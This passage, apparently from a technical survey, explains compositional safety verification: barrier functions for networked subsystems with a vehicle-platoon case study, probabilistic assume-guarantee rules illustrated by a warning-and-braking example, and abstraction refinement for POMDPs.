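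Their second scheme uses barrier functions of the estimates alone, with the same kind of safety margin for estimation errors that Lesser and Abate use for a single system. This takes less computation but usually gives a looser bound. In both schemes, a sum-of-squares program searches for polynomial barrier functions one subsystem at a time instead of over the whole network's variables at once.

The case study applies both schemes to adaptive cruise control for a platoon of vehicles. A platoon is a favourable case if each car reacts only to the one in front, because disturbances then travel only backwards. Cars that also responded to the one behind would create feedback loops.

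### Assumptions about the rest of the system

*Assume-guarantee* reasoning is a more general way to combine components that run in parallel. *Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) traces it to Jones's rely-guarantee method and Pnueli's proof system for temporal logic. The basic rule for two components is

$$\frac{M_1 \models A \qquad\quad \langle A \rangle\, M_2\, \langle G \rangle}{M_1 \parallel M_2 \models G} .$$

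The first premise is that $M_1$ satisfies an assumption $A$. The second is that $M_2$ satisfies the guarantee $G$ in any environment that satisfies $A$. It follows that $M_1$ and $M_2$ together satisfy $G$, and checking this doesn't require building the combined model.

In the probabilistic version, $A$ and $G$ come with minimum probabilities. Suppose a warning system raises the alarm in time with probability at least 0.98 and, after a timely alarm, a braking system stops the car with probability at least 0.99. The car then stops in time with probability at least $0.98 \times 0.99$, or about 0.97, even if the brakes always fail without a warning. *Assume-Guarantee Verification for Probabilistic Systems* shows how to check such premises with linear programming. Here, the second premise holds if the linear program finds no policy under which the warning is reliable enough but the car stops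 less than 97% of the time.

Finding a good assumption is often the hard part. Domain experts can sometimes supply one, and researchers have adapted learning algorithms such as $L^*$ to generate assumptions. The 2023 string-diagram paper argues that parallel composition needs a much richer summary of each component than the exit probabilities that suffice for rooms.

These rules were first developed for full observation, but if their premises hold for every policy that sees the full state, the conclusion also holds for every policy that uses only observations. *Assume-guarantee reasoning framework for MDP-POMDP* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2016) directly addresses systems that combine fully and partially observed components.

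Any rule meant to be less pessimistic by limiting what the controllers see must account for information passed between components. As with the lock whose response time reveals its code, a guarantee that relies on information being hidden from $M_2$ can fail if $M_1$ passes that information on. To prevent this, an engineer can check $M_2$ against all-seeing policies or include in the assumption a limit on what $M_1$ reveals.

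Assumptions also have to be small enough to save work. Abstraction can produce small models by merging similar states. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for POMDPs* (Zhang, Wu and Lin, 2017) starts with a very coarse abstraction whose states keep their observation labels. If the abstraction meets a limit on the probability of failing within $k$ steps, so does the original POMDP. If not, a model checker returns a finite set of paths whose combined probability exceeds the limit, and the method tests them on the original. If the paths are real, the original violates the limit too. Otherwise the method splits some merged states and tries again.

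Zhang and colleagues prove that this process always reaches a correct answer, which is possible because the time limit makes the problem decidable. In the worst case, the method may have to split the states until the abstraction is nearly as large as the original. Assumptions that describe only which sequences of events are possible can be smaller still, but they leave out the probabilities, so a proof may fail even though the system is safe.
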